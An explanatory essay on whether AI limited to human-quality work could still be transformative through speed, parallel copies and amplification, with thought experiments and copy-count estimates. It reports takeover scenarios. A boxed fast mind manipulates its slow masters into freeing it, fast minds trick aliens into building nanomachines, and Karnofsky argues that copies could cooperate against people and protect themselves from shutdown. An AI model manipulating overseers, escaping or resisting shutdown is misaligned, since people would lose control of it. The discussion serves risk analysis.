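# Speed, parallel copies and amplification as routes to transformative AI within a human-quality ceiling

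## The imitation ceiling and three ways to get more from human-quality work

The imitation ceiling is the claim that an AI system that learns by copying people can do any single piece of work at best about as well as an expert human. It comes up in arguments about the future of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they get much of their ability from predicting text that people wrote. Some writers find the claim comforting, since society seems able to handle a machine no cleverer than a good lawyer or engineer. The usual reply is that a workforce can be powerful without any brilliant members. AI could produce human-quality work much faster than people do, a very large number of copies of one model could run at once, or copies could be organised to do together what none could do alone. Any of these might be enough for transformative AI, meaning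 AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Developers train the strongest current models by reinforcement learning as well as imitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer, whether or not a person would have reached it the same way. Models with this extra training have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The human-quality ceiling is therefore an assumption. If a system's work did stay at human quality, how much could speed, numbers and organisation add?

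### How learning from text leads to a ceiling

Training starts with an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token the author wrote, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token slightly more probable. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples. To generate text, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again.

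Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, stresses how odd it is that a model that has only learned to predict text turns an observation (the next letter is "a") directly into a behaviour (write "a"). People do not work that way. Someone who takes up skateboarding because a friend skateboards does it out of admiration for the friend, and might avoid skateboards if an enemy owned one. The model imitates without any such motive.

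The general name for this is imitation learning, which the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines as acquiring a policy, or rule for how to act, by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. A well-known weakness of the method is that the learner picks up the expert's mistakes along with the skill, even if it imitates perfectly. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the result as a performance "ceiling" set by the quality of the demonstrations.

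For language models, the clearest statement of the idea is in Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *On the future of language models* (2023), though he notes that he does not work directly on the models. He thinks that when a model learns a skill by emulating human writing, it has less left to gain as it gets closer to matching that writing, so progress should slow somewhere near the best human performance. He is responding to a common argument that nothing is special about human ability, so a system that is improving quickly as it nears human level will probably keep improving quickly beyond it. He calls it "a mistake-in-principle" to project the trend from OpenAI's GPT-2 through GPT-4 far into the superhuman range.

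Cotton-Barratt applies the argument only to what a model has absorbed from its texts, such as knowledge of the law or skill at strategic advice. He exempts abilities that belong to the training process, such as how well the system learns a language in the first place. A reader's comment under the essay adds that the same kind of network, trained on the output of weather stations, will predict their readings with an accuracy unrelated to how good people are at the task. So the ceiling comes from the human authorship of the data, not from the design of the network. Its height is also in dispute, since Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a person's words is harder than being that person. Cotton-Barratt agrees that a perfect predictor would be superhuman, but he describes real models, which have limited data and computation, as "inebriated"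 approximations of it.

He still thought language models could be important. In his summary of claims, he writes that a version of "speed superintelligence" could be transformative "even while performance on individual tasks is still firmly human level". He compares the models to a large workforce of fairly expert people who are expensive to train, then work very fast for a small fraction of the minimum wage, but are all a bit drunk and only work from home. He based a rough estimate of their wage on GPT-4's price in mid-2023, about $0.10 per 1,000 tokens. That many tokens is around 750 words, or ten minutes of typing at 75 words a minute, so the work costs about 60 cents an hour, perhaps 5% of a rich country's minimum wage.

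Cheap labour changes the most where demand rises sharply as prices fall. Cotton-Barratt names expert advice, software engineering and management, and guesses that automating all three might change the world on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. He rates research and "executive capacity" (forming plans to change the world and carrying them out) even higher, but expects them to be harder to automate because drunkenness is more of a handicap there. This is one person's judgement, with no growth model behind it, but it shows how someone can firmly believe in the ceiling and still expect upheaval beneath it.

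### One report, produced three ways

Suppose a report takes an expert 100 hours to write, and a model can write it at human quality. "Human quality" means that each piece of the model's work is no better than what a human expert could produce given the same time to think.

*Speed* is the number of hours of human-equivalent thinking that one copy of the model does per hour of clock time. One copy at 100 times human speed finishes the report in an hour. The client gets the report that the expert would have written, and because it follows a single line of thought, the last chapter can build on all the earlier ones. Speed does not shorten waits for outside events, such as an interview scheduled for Thursday or a laboratory test that runs for a week.

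A *copy* is one running instance of a trained model. Once a model is trained, its developer can run as many copies as the hardware allows. A hundred copies working at ordinary human speed also do 100 hours of thinking per clock hour, but how much this helps depends heavily on the job. If a hundred clients each want a report that takes 100 hours of work, the copies can write one each and finish them all after 100 hours. If a single client wants one report soon, the copies have to share the work, and at best they finish in an hour. But if 40 of the 100 hours consist of steps that each depend on the one before, such as analysis that needs the data and recommendations that need the analysis, sharing speeds up only the other 60 hours. The report then takes at least 40.6 hours, not counting time spent briefing the copies and combining their drafts.

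This is why many workers are an imperfect substitute for one fast worker. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, though groups may be an exception when they bring together different knowledge and approaches, as they often do.

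A hundred copies of one model probably bring less of that variety than a hundred people would, although a prompt can make a copy imitate a particular kind of author. However, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that identical copies can share what they learn directly, by averaging the updates to their weights, whereas people have to put their experience into words that colleagues may misunderstand.

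*Amplification* means combining many calls to a model, usually by splitting a task into parts, so that the whole can do more than one call can. If each copy in the example could work for only an hour, no copy could write the report alone, however many there were, but a tree of helpers might manage it. One copy takes the commission and breaks it into ten questions, each of which goes to a helper, and each helper splits its question among ten more. The copies at the bottom answer, the copies in the middle combine the answers, and the copy at the top writes the report from ten summaries. That takes 111 copies, each working for no more than an hour. Another layer would bring the number to 1,111, enough for a report that no single expert would have time to write. (Theorists study an idealised tree of this sort, called HCH, with people in place of models.) This works only if the commission splits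 into questions that a helper can answer without seeing the rest.

Amplification can also be much simpler than a tree. Cotton-Barratt notes that language models already did better in 2023 when prompted to think out loud, or when a program ran them several times and took a vote. Since models can easily be given more time to think, he expects reflection to make their work better than their own snap judgements, and so possibly better than human ones. He adds that if this were the only way to improve, the limit might be "what groups of humans going slowly and carefully could do". That would still be a high limit, because careful groups of people have produced most of modern science and engineering.

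The gains from these methods also multiply. A hundred copies, each running at 100 times human speed, do 10,000 hours (about five working years) of expert thinking in one hour.

### What the ceiling rules out

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a similar division. He defines superintelligence as an intellect far beyond people in practically every field that matters, and describes three forms of it. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions of these forms. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter", a difference illustrated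 by the gap between people and other animals.

The ceiling, if it holds, rules out quality superintelligence in a single copy but does not limit speed. It also allows collective superintelligence, though many human-quality copies would not automatically achieve it. Bostrom's definition requires more than any existing organisation can do, and large companies and universities are already collections of human-quality minds. A thousand copies that duplicate each other's work would fall well short. *From AGI to ASI* judges a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely once AI collectives and organisations count, and expects diminishing returns or hard limits on computing power to decide where progress stops. Anyone who accepts the ceiling would therefore want to know how quickly returns diminish.

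The line between speed and quality is less clear than Bostrom's definitions suggest. Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines speeding up an agent and its surroundings by the same factor, and observes that only the pace of their interaction changes. If only the agent speeds up, it has longer to think before each event. Many algorithms return better answers with more computation, so its decisions improve, and an onlooker would reasonably call it more intelligent. A negotiator who had a week to think between any two sentences from the other side would seem brilliant, even though she could have reached each of her ideas in a week at normal speed. This is why the definition of human quality fixes the time to think, so that an answer that would take an expert a month still counts as human-quality work when a fast copy gives it within hours.

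Bostrom also separates what a form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly. He argues that each form could eventually bring about the others. A large or fast workforce of human-quality researchers might design a system of superhuman quality, as human researchers might, but sooner. If he is right, a ceiling on one generation of systems would not limit what that generation could build.

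### Why some people find the ceiling reassuring

The ceiling is comforting partly because, if models level off near human skill, progress past that point may be slow, giving people time to react. Cotton-Barratt thinks the ceiling makes it more likely that several years of transformative growth, rather than weeks or months, would come before anything truly wild. A commenter on his essay says slow progress beyond the human level could be "a really good thing". Holden Karnofsky, in *Success without dignity* (2023), builds a hopeful scenario around a first generation of systems that are "human-level-ish" and safe, though he still describes them as very powerful.

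Byrnes argues that a model whose competence comes from copying people also picks up their habits. When people are kind, it is usually not the first step of a plot, so the same is probably true of a good imitation of people. In mid-2025 he credited imitation with about 99% of the competence of language models. He illustrated this with invented odds of a model producing a difficult proof: one in 10^50 before any training, 0.1% after learning from text, 1% after reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Learning from text accounts for nearly all of the improvement measured in powers of ten, but almost all of the gain in the number of proofs produced comes from the last step, which owes least to imitation. Byrnes warns that his reassurance weakens as reinforcement learning grows, because it selects for success by whatever means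 work. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the strongest form of the case for pure imitators, arguing that since no human has ever gained total control over humanity, a faithful imitation of one very probably would not.

The two kinds of comfort concern separate questions, and answering one leaves the other open. Whether human-quality systems could be powerful enough to matter depends on how fast they run, how many there are, and how well the work divides. Whether they would behave as safely as the people they imitate depends on how well human habits hold up at speeds and in numbers that no group of humans has experienced. The human standard is also not especially safe. In another comment on Cotton-Barratt's essay, a reader cites Joseph Stalin and objects that power corrupts people too, so agents that imitate competent people and run cheaply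 and faster than real time are plenty to worry about.

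## Thought experiments about human-quality minds that run faster

Nobody has yet encountered a human-quality mind that thinks thousands of times faster than a person, so writers have had to imagine one. The best-known attempts come from Nick Bostrom, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. All of them give their fast minds something besides speed, and these additions often account for much of what happens in the thought experiments.

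### What the thought experiments assume besides speed

Bostrom's version is the closest to pure speed. In *Forms of Superintelligence*, the third chapter of his 2014 book, he imagines a whole brain emulation, a program that copies the workings of a human brain closely enough to think as its owner did. At 10,000 times human speed, it would need only seconds to read a book and an afternoon to write a doctoral thesis. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost to stop. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation could order a new one, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before the cup hit the carpet. (Bostrom allows several hours for this, which is generous. A cup falls one metre in a little under half a second, or about 75 minutes at that speed.)

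A much faster mind would prefer digital work and interacting with other fast minds. Long-distance communication would also seem slower to it. Light travels about a million times faster than a jet, so to a mind running at a million times human speed, a message to the far side of the globe would seem to take as long as a jet flight there does now. Bostrom therefore expects very fast minds that work together to move into computers in the same building.

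In his endnotes, he argues that a millionfold speed-up of the emulation is physically possible, partly because transistors switch more than a million times as often as neurons fire. He is less sure that a human-like mind could use all that time. After thousands of subjective years it might go mad or fall into a rut, and a mind with limited memory would eventually have to forget something for each new thing it learned.

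*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) had already used speed to argue that nobody could safely lock up an advanced AI. Vinge asks readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He is confident that within a few years of their own time, each lasting about half a minute for the masters, the prisoners could think of "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. The prisoners need no extra intelligence, but they do need patience, some understanding of the masters, and masters who act on advice. Vinge calls a sped-up mind of human quality "weak superhumanity" and guesses that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a millionfold speed is tens of thousands of years of thought.

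In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity is the fast mind. Stars begin to flicker at one bit per second, sending about four million bits over a month and a half. A second batch arrives ten years later. The batches are frames of a moving picture, sent by slow aliens whose computer is apparently simulating our universe. Physicists work out the laws of the aliens' world from a handful of frames. Much later, humanity persuades the aliens to give it internet access and tricks one of them into mixing vials that arrive by post, which produces the first nanomachines. The time from the first conversation to the nanomachines is three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity, a speed ratio of about 60 billion.

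Yudkowsky gives his humans many advantages besides speed. Their average IQ is 140, so one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Almost all of Earth's brainpower goes into the problem, and people cooperate and keep records for longer than any species of ape has existed. Most of humanity waits in cold storage while a crew of nine cloned geniuses, replaced each generation, runs the planet. The aliens are also dim, and their Einsteins might match human undergraduates. In the last line, the narrator says that "we were smarter than them, and thought faster". Yudkowsky's own moral is about how much a good reasoner can infer from very little data, which has more to do with the quality of thought than its speed.

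Even so, his planet of geniuses still needs new observations after a decade of thought. After years of work on the first frame, the physicists are left with two theories. One treats the picture as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The first 128 bits of the second frame, about two minutes of flickering, rule out the leading versions of that theory, and the third frame forces a major revision of the other.

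*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) imagines an economy of emulated people, or "ems", and uses standard economics and physics to predict how they would live. A typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, so one typical em costs about as much as 1,000 at human speed. He also assumes that employers copy only the best workers. Most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, and ems are about as elite as today's heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. They work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, often in teams that employers copy whole. Their minds grow inflexible with experience, so they have to retire after a few subjective centuries, and at the typical speed three centuries take less than four months of calendar time.

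Hanson's scenario is the most detailed of these thought experiments, and in it copying contributes more to growth than speed does. He expects the economy to double in size every few weeks, mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make other equipment. He also credits stronger competition and the greater importance of computers. He considers it a myth that fast minds would explain this growth, writing that speed "should not much increase growth".

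### Whether enough speed amounts to quality

After his prisoner example, Vinge imagines a dog that thinks enormously faster than other dogs. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asks, clearly expecting the answer no. Rewiring the dog's brain first might help, but that would be a change in quality. Some problems may be as far beyond people as algebra is beyond dogs, and if so, extra time would not solve them.

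One reply from the theory of computation is that a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation a computer can by following written instructions step by step. Dogs cannot do this. A fast enough person could therefore run the program of a far cleverer mind by hand and get the same answers. Bostrom accepts that an average human is equal to any superintelligence in this formal sense.

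The equality matters little in practice. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need more than 6,000 years to produce that token, and a person working a million times faster would still need over two days.

The reply also assumes that somebody already has the cleverer mind's program. Bostrom points out that a person with an IQ of 85 could learn to operate a Turing machine (a simple, general-purpose theoretical computer) but would presumably never discover general relativity. A faster mind would not solve this by searching blindly for the program, because the number of possible programs doubles with each added bit of length. A millionfold speed-up lets a searcher cover programs only about 20 bits longer.

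Congenital amusia is a closer comparison than the dog. Bostrom mentions it as evidence that some talents need specialised brain circuitry. People with the condition mostly think normally but cannot recognise simple tunes, and a thousand years of listening might not change that. They could, however, measure the pitch of each note with an instrument and look up the sequence in a songbook. This method is slow, but thinking faster would make it practical. Fast human-quality minds would gain most on problems that have a slow workaround like this one.

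Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, argues that speed is a poor substitute for intelligence in language models. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself at a runaway pace. He first argues that imitation limits a model's intelligence. A bigger model simulates human authors more accurately, but a perfect simulation of someone with an IQ of 100 still has an IQ of 100.

Dearnaley then lists the advantages of a smarter mind over a duller one. It solves the same problems faster and with fewer mistakes, reliably solves some that the duller mind solves only occasionally, and can solve others that the duller mind has no chance of solving. These new abilities combine in ways that are hard to foresee, and they build up further when a society of such minds teaches its young. Dearnaley considers the later items the important ones, and speed mostly provides the earlier ones. He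 writes that an average person with ten times the speed, ten times the vocabulary and almost no errors would be "nothing like as scary" as a well-educated mind with an IQ of 1,000.

The comparison favors the genius, who gets generations of brilliant predecessors while the fast mind gets none. A factor of ten is also small beside Bostrom's 10,000. Dearnaley himself doubts that an IQ of 1,000 means much, but his distinction between unlikely and impossible is useful. If a human-quality mind has a one-in-a-million chance of solving some problem in a year of thought, then at a million times human speed it should succeed after about a year of clock time. If the chance is zero, more speed doesn't help. Nobody knows how many important problems are unlikely to be solved by such a mind and how many are impossible for it, and human history is a weak guide because people have had so little time to try.

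Dearnaley also doubts that human-quality models could quickly write the training data for something smarter. He supposes that a model could extrapolate from the cleverest human authors to an IQ of about 240. Going further would require a new internet's worth of text written at that level. If a mind 2.4 times as capable needs 2.4 times the computation and 2.4 times as much text to learn from, this takes almost six times as much computation as simulating the writing of the first internet, and each later step takes even more. He admits he chose one of his growth assumptions partly because it gave an interesting result. He still thinks cheap agents only a little smarter than the smartest human would bring very fast scientific and economic progress.

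In at least one current model, extra thinking time improved results, but with sharply falling returns. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of an OpenAI model, released in September 2026, that users can set to think for longer or shorter. At the lowest setting, the model wrote 10 million tokens across a broad set of tests and scored 43, about the median for comparable models. With 26 million tokens it scored 55, far above the median. Doubling the tokens again, to 54 million, added only two points. The model was trained partly by reinforcement learning, so a model trained only by imitation might gain less from extra thinking time.

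### How much the outside world slows a fast mind

Most projects involve waiting as well as thinking. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as the remaining parts allow, and his arithmetic fits any project. Let *p* be the share of the project's time that goes on thinking and *s* the speed of the thinker. The thinking shrinks to *p*/*s* of the original time, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*. Hence:

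speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A 100-day project might involve 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for test results, deliveries and signatures. A mind running at 100 times human speed would do the thinking in 0.8 days and finish the project in 20.8 days, about 4.8 times as fast as a human. Even an infinitely fast mind would need 20 days. If the project instead involved 99 days of thinking and one day of waiting, the mind running at 100 times human speed would finish in just under two days, about 50 times as fast as a human.

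| Share of time spent thinking | 10 times human speed | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

Mathematics belongs near the bottom of the table because a mathematician needs no laboratory and a program can check a sufficiently detailed proof. Small programming tasks are similar, because automatic tests show whether the code works. In a postscript to his essay, Dearnaley exempts mathematics, and perhaps coding, from his pessimism for this reason. He contrasts them with sciences where confirming that a result is correct and valuable takes much longer. Building work belongs near the top because, for example, concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, however quickly the engineer thinks.

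Hanson's ems face the same limit. Hanson expects very local production and hardly any space travel, because a trip across town seems so slow to an em running at 1,000 times human speed. A conversation in virtual reality works well only if the ems are within about 15 kilometres of each other. A signal covers that distance and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which feels to them like a tenth of a second, close to the limit of human reactions.

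The formula treats the amount of waiting as fixed, but a fast thinker can reduce it by thinking more. In the 100-day project, suppose the mind that runs 100 times faster does ten times as much thinking as a person would and halves the waiting by designing better experiments. The thinking now takes 8 days and the waiting 10, so the project takes 18 days instead of 20.8. Yudkowsky's physicists are an extreme case, doing a decade of theoretical work on every frame. A fast mind can also work on other projects while it waits, so its total output may grow much more than the pace of any one project.

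The time spent waiting for people may be the hardest to shorten. In Cotra and Narayanan's debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI systems will have to learn many jobs inside real organisations. This takes time, and few customers want to use a system while it is still making expensive mistakes. He expects the economic effects to spread over decades. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replies that skills learned from games, code and simulations might carry over to messier work, which would remove much of the wait. Narayanan agrees that this would count heavily against his view.

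Their deeper disagreement is about which activities to focus on. Narayanan considers the whole economy, including cautious fields such as medicine and law. Cotra focuses on where explosive effects could first appear. She suggests research inside AI companies (though shortages of computing power may slow that too) and harmful uses, which regulation does not hold back in the same way. In Amdahl's terms, Narayanan is thinking of the average *p* and Cotra of the highest. A low average is good evidence that most industries will change slowly, but it provides little evidence about the exceptions.

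Response time is also a better measure than the time to finish a project when minds are competing. Narayanan describes the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking competition between automated systems that an American defence research agency ran until 2016. Defenders had to respond within seconds, whereas human teams might take days or weeks. Large organisations are especially exposed to fast opponents. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a shop worker can confront a thief at once, while her company may need months or years to work out better procedures.

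### How fast models write in 2026

Today's models are far slower than the minds Bostrom imagines. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra, at 45 to 49 tokens per second, depending on the setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 55 to 69 tokens per second for that model, which Anthropic released in September. At 750 words per 1,000 tokens, the two models write between 2,000 and 3,100 words a minute. That is roughly 8 to 12 times as fast as adults read (around 250 words a minute) and 27 to 41 times as fast as Cotton-Barratt's typist (75 words a minute).

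Customers can pay twice the price for a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster, according to Anthropic's product page for the newer model, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The two fastest models in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5, are quicker still, but they are not the most capable.

Speed of thought has no agreed unit, and words per minute are only a rough guide to it. GPT-6 Astra produces about one page every 14 seconds. An expert who spends 100 hours on a 50-page report averages two hours a page, so the model would be about 500 times faster if it wrote the report straight out. If it first wrote 20 pages of reasoning for every page of the report, it would be about 24 times faster. GPT-6 Astra took between 3 and 19 minutes per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, but a speed ratio can't be calculated from these figures without times for people on the same tasks.

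A fair guess is that the best models work at about 30 times human speed on tasks that need long reasoning. That is much closer to Dearnaley's tenfold mind than to Bostrom's emulation, but for many projects it already provides most of the speedup possible from faster thinking. If thinking takes 80% of a project's time, a mind at 30 times human speed makes the project 4.4 times faster, and a mind at 10,000 times human speed would make it only 5 times faster. If thinking takes 99% of the time, the same increase in thinking speed raises the project's speedup from 23 times to 99 times. Faster hardware would therefore help mathematics and software far more than fields that depend on laboratories or building sites.

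## Estimates of how many copies could run

Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training has enough chips to run many copies at once. Forecasters' estimates of the number of human-level copies range from about 20,000 to several hundred million. They disagree mainly about how much computing power the developer will have and how much of it an hour of human-quality work will use.

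### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky gave the best-known estimate in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. (Cold Takes is his blog.) He wanted to show that AI systems could overpower humanity without being any cleverer than people. He imagines that around 2036 a company trains a system that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Both figures draw on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain as a guide to how much computation such a system would need. The rest is one division:

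10^30 operations / 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computation used in training would therefore be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. The number that could run at once depends on how long the training took. Chips that did all 10^30 operations in four months could run more than 900 million copies at once.

Three hundred million is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, reserves included, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. These comparisons understate how much the copies could work, because a full-time employee works around 2,000 of the 8,766 hours in a year and a copy can run for all of them. The 300 million copies would therefore work as many hours as 1.3 billion employees.

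Karnofsky treats this as a starting point. The copies could earn money to buy more hardware and look for ways to run on less computation. He thinks the population might soon reach billions. He argues that humanity would have "a civilization-level problem" if beings with human-like skills were about as numerous as people and tried to take power from them. He compares the copies to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

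The result depends heavily on the two inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, and with her figure the count drops to 30 million. He also assumes a training run that is very large by present standards. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the largest runs to reach about 2 × 10^28 operations in early 2027. If a run of that size were enough to produce a human-level system, Karnofsky's method would give about 6 million copies.

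One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, and the resulting balance of power will stop any of them from bringing down civilisation. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable answer to many horror stories about new military technology. He doesn't think it helps if the AIs as a group have different goals from people and are willing to work together, because the AIs of rival owners would then be on the same side. That is a demanding condition. Copies of one model might cooperate easily, but models from rival developers have less in common, and their owners can set them to watch each other. Estimates of how many copies could run also don't show whether the copies would turn against people.

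People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for hostile AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find a way to protect itself, especially if AIs around the world cooperated. The calculation of how many copies could run is not evidence for this, because whether the AIs could protect themselves depends on how carefully people guard their computers.

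Managing so many workers would also be a problem. A company that hired a million people tomorrow would not get a million people's worth of work from them, because somebody would have to assign and order the tasks and stop the newcomers from duplicating each other's work. Jobs made up of separate requests avoid most of this. Copies could also manage other copies, and companies will probably have had years of practice with weaker systems by then. Karnofsky's conclusion can hold even if much of the copies' effort is wasted. If poor management wasted 99% of it, 300 million copies would still do the work of 3 million, which is more people than any employer in the world has.

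### Epoch AI's seven million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI could match about 7 million human workers on the tasks its existing models could do. The 90% interval was 400,000 to around 300 million.

The calculation begins with the number of tokens that OpenAI's models could produce in a day, which Epoch estimated in two ways. The first starts from OpenAI's hardware for running models, which was equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) and could perform roughly 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, its flagship at the time, probably needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second starts from ChatGPT's use, about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who connect their own software to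 the model, that comes to 20 trillion tokens. Epoch combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion.

The two methods give very different answers for how many tokens make up a day's work. People think at around 380 words a minute, so eight hours of thought is about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, assuming that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

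The alternative is to count the tokens an AI uses to finish a task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has timed people on software jobs such as debugging a program. Epoch found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a job that took a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of such work takes between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens on these jobs as a person's thinking would contain. On other jobs, such as translation, it can use far fewer than a person's thinking would, so Epoch did not rely on the software tasks alone.

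Epoch warned that OpenAI could not have done the jobs of 7 million employees, because people could do many tasks that the models could not do with any amount of computation. The figure applies only to tasks the models could do, where the savings were already large. For example, an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 with an engineer and $1 to $10 with GPT-5. The world's workforce is several hundred times larger than 7 million, but 7 million is about 700 times the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch put at roughly 10,000 people.

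Future work may also need more tokens than debugging does. The 2026 post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* argues that the easiest tasks may be automated first. Work that requires more context and judgement, and is harder to break into parts, might take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens per workday. At 100 million tokens a day, OpenAI's 19 trillion would support only 190,000 workers.

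Epoch compared its result with the brain-based method that Karnofsky used. If a brain does 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 of them, roughly 70 times fewer than 7 million. (Epoch's post puts the gap at 500 times, which does not match its own figures.)

Counting tokens also gives a version of Karnofsky's calculation that requires no guess about the brain. Training takes around six operations per weight for each token, and generating a token takes around two, so the computation used to train a model could generate about three times as many tokens as the model learned from, whatever its size. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a rough figure of 10 trillion training tokens for a model at the level of GPT-4. The same computation could then generate about 30 trillion tokens, equivalent to 125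 million days of human thought, or the work of half a million people for a year. Reaching Karnofsky's hundreds of millions would require much larger training runs or models that do more with each token.

### Counts from budgets and chip forecasts

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached a much lower number by starting from money. His post *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* dates from around the end of 2024. He supposes that the first AIs to match top human experts at work such as AI research arrive in about three years, and that they cost ten times as much per hour as the experts, whom he prices at $300 an hour. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing in 2024. If its spending triples every year, it will have about $15 million worth of computing per hour by then. An AI can also work about four times as many hours in a week as a person. This gives:

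($15 million / $300) / 10 × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents

The spending assumption has held up so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony by its president that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. The factor of ten is an illustrative assumption, and Greenblatt calls the calculation "low-effort". He also expects the shortage to be brief, and wrote in a reply to a reader that it might last three months or less because the new AIs would help make AI cheaper.

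Dean bases his estimates on chips. He forecasts that in early 2027 the leading AI company will run 300,000 copies of a model that he describes as about as able as a median human researcher, though already superhuman at coding. Each copy would write 230 tokens a second, or about 17 times human thinking speed by his measure, and together they would do as much thinking as 5 million people. By the end of 2027, he forecasts, the company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power. People often quote this later figure alongside the other estimates, but those copies are superintelligent and so exceed the human-quality ceiling.

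| Estimate | Method | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Training computation divided by running cost | 10^30 operations to train, 10^14 per second to run | 300 million copies for a year |
| Greenblatt, about end of 2024 | Computing budget divided by cost of expert work | $15 million an hour; AI costs 10 times as much as a $300-an-hour expert | 20,000 top-expert equivalents |
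| Dean, early 2027 | Forecast of chips and model size | 6% of the leading company's computing power; median-researcher quality | 300,000 copies at 17 times human speed |
| Dean, end of 2027 | Same | 6% of computing power; superintelligent quality | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Tokens compared with human thought | 19 trillion tokens a day; 240,000 per workday | 80 million workers |
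| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Tokens compared with finished tasks | 19 trillion tokens a day; 0.8 to 8 million per workday | 2.4 to 24 million workers |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The two token methods combined | As above, with wide uncertainty | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Operations compared with the brain | 10^25 operations a day; 10^15 per second to run | 100,000 workers |

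The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 15,000, but most of the gaps are easy to explain. Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies and Epoch's brain-based estimate of 100,000 use the same method. Karnofsky assumes about 270 times as much computation per year as OpenAI was using to run its models in 2025, and that imitating a brain takes a tenth of the computation Epoch assumes. Multiplied together, those two differences account for the whole gap.

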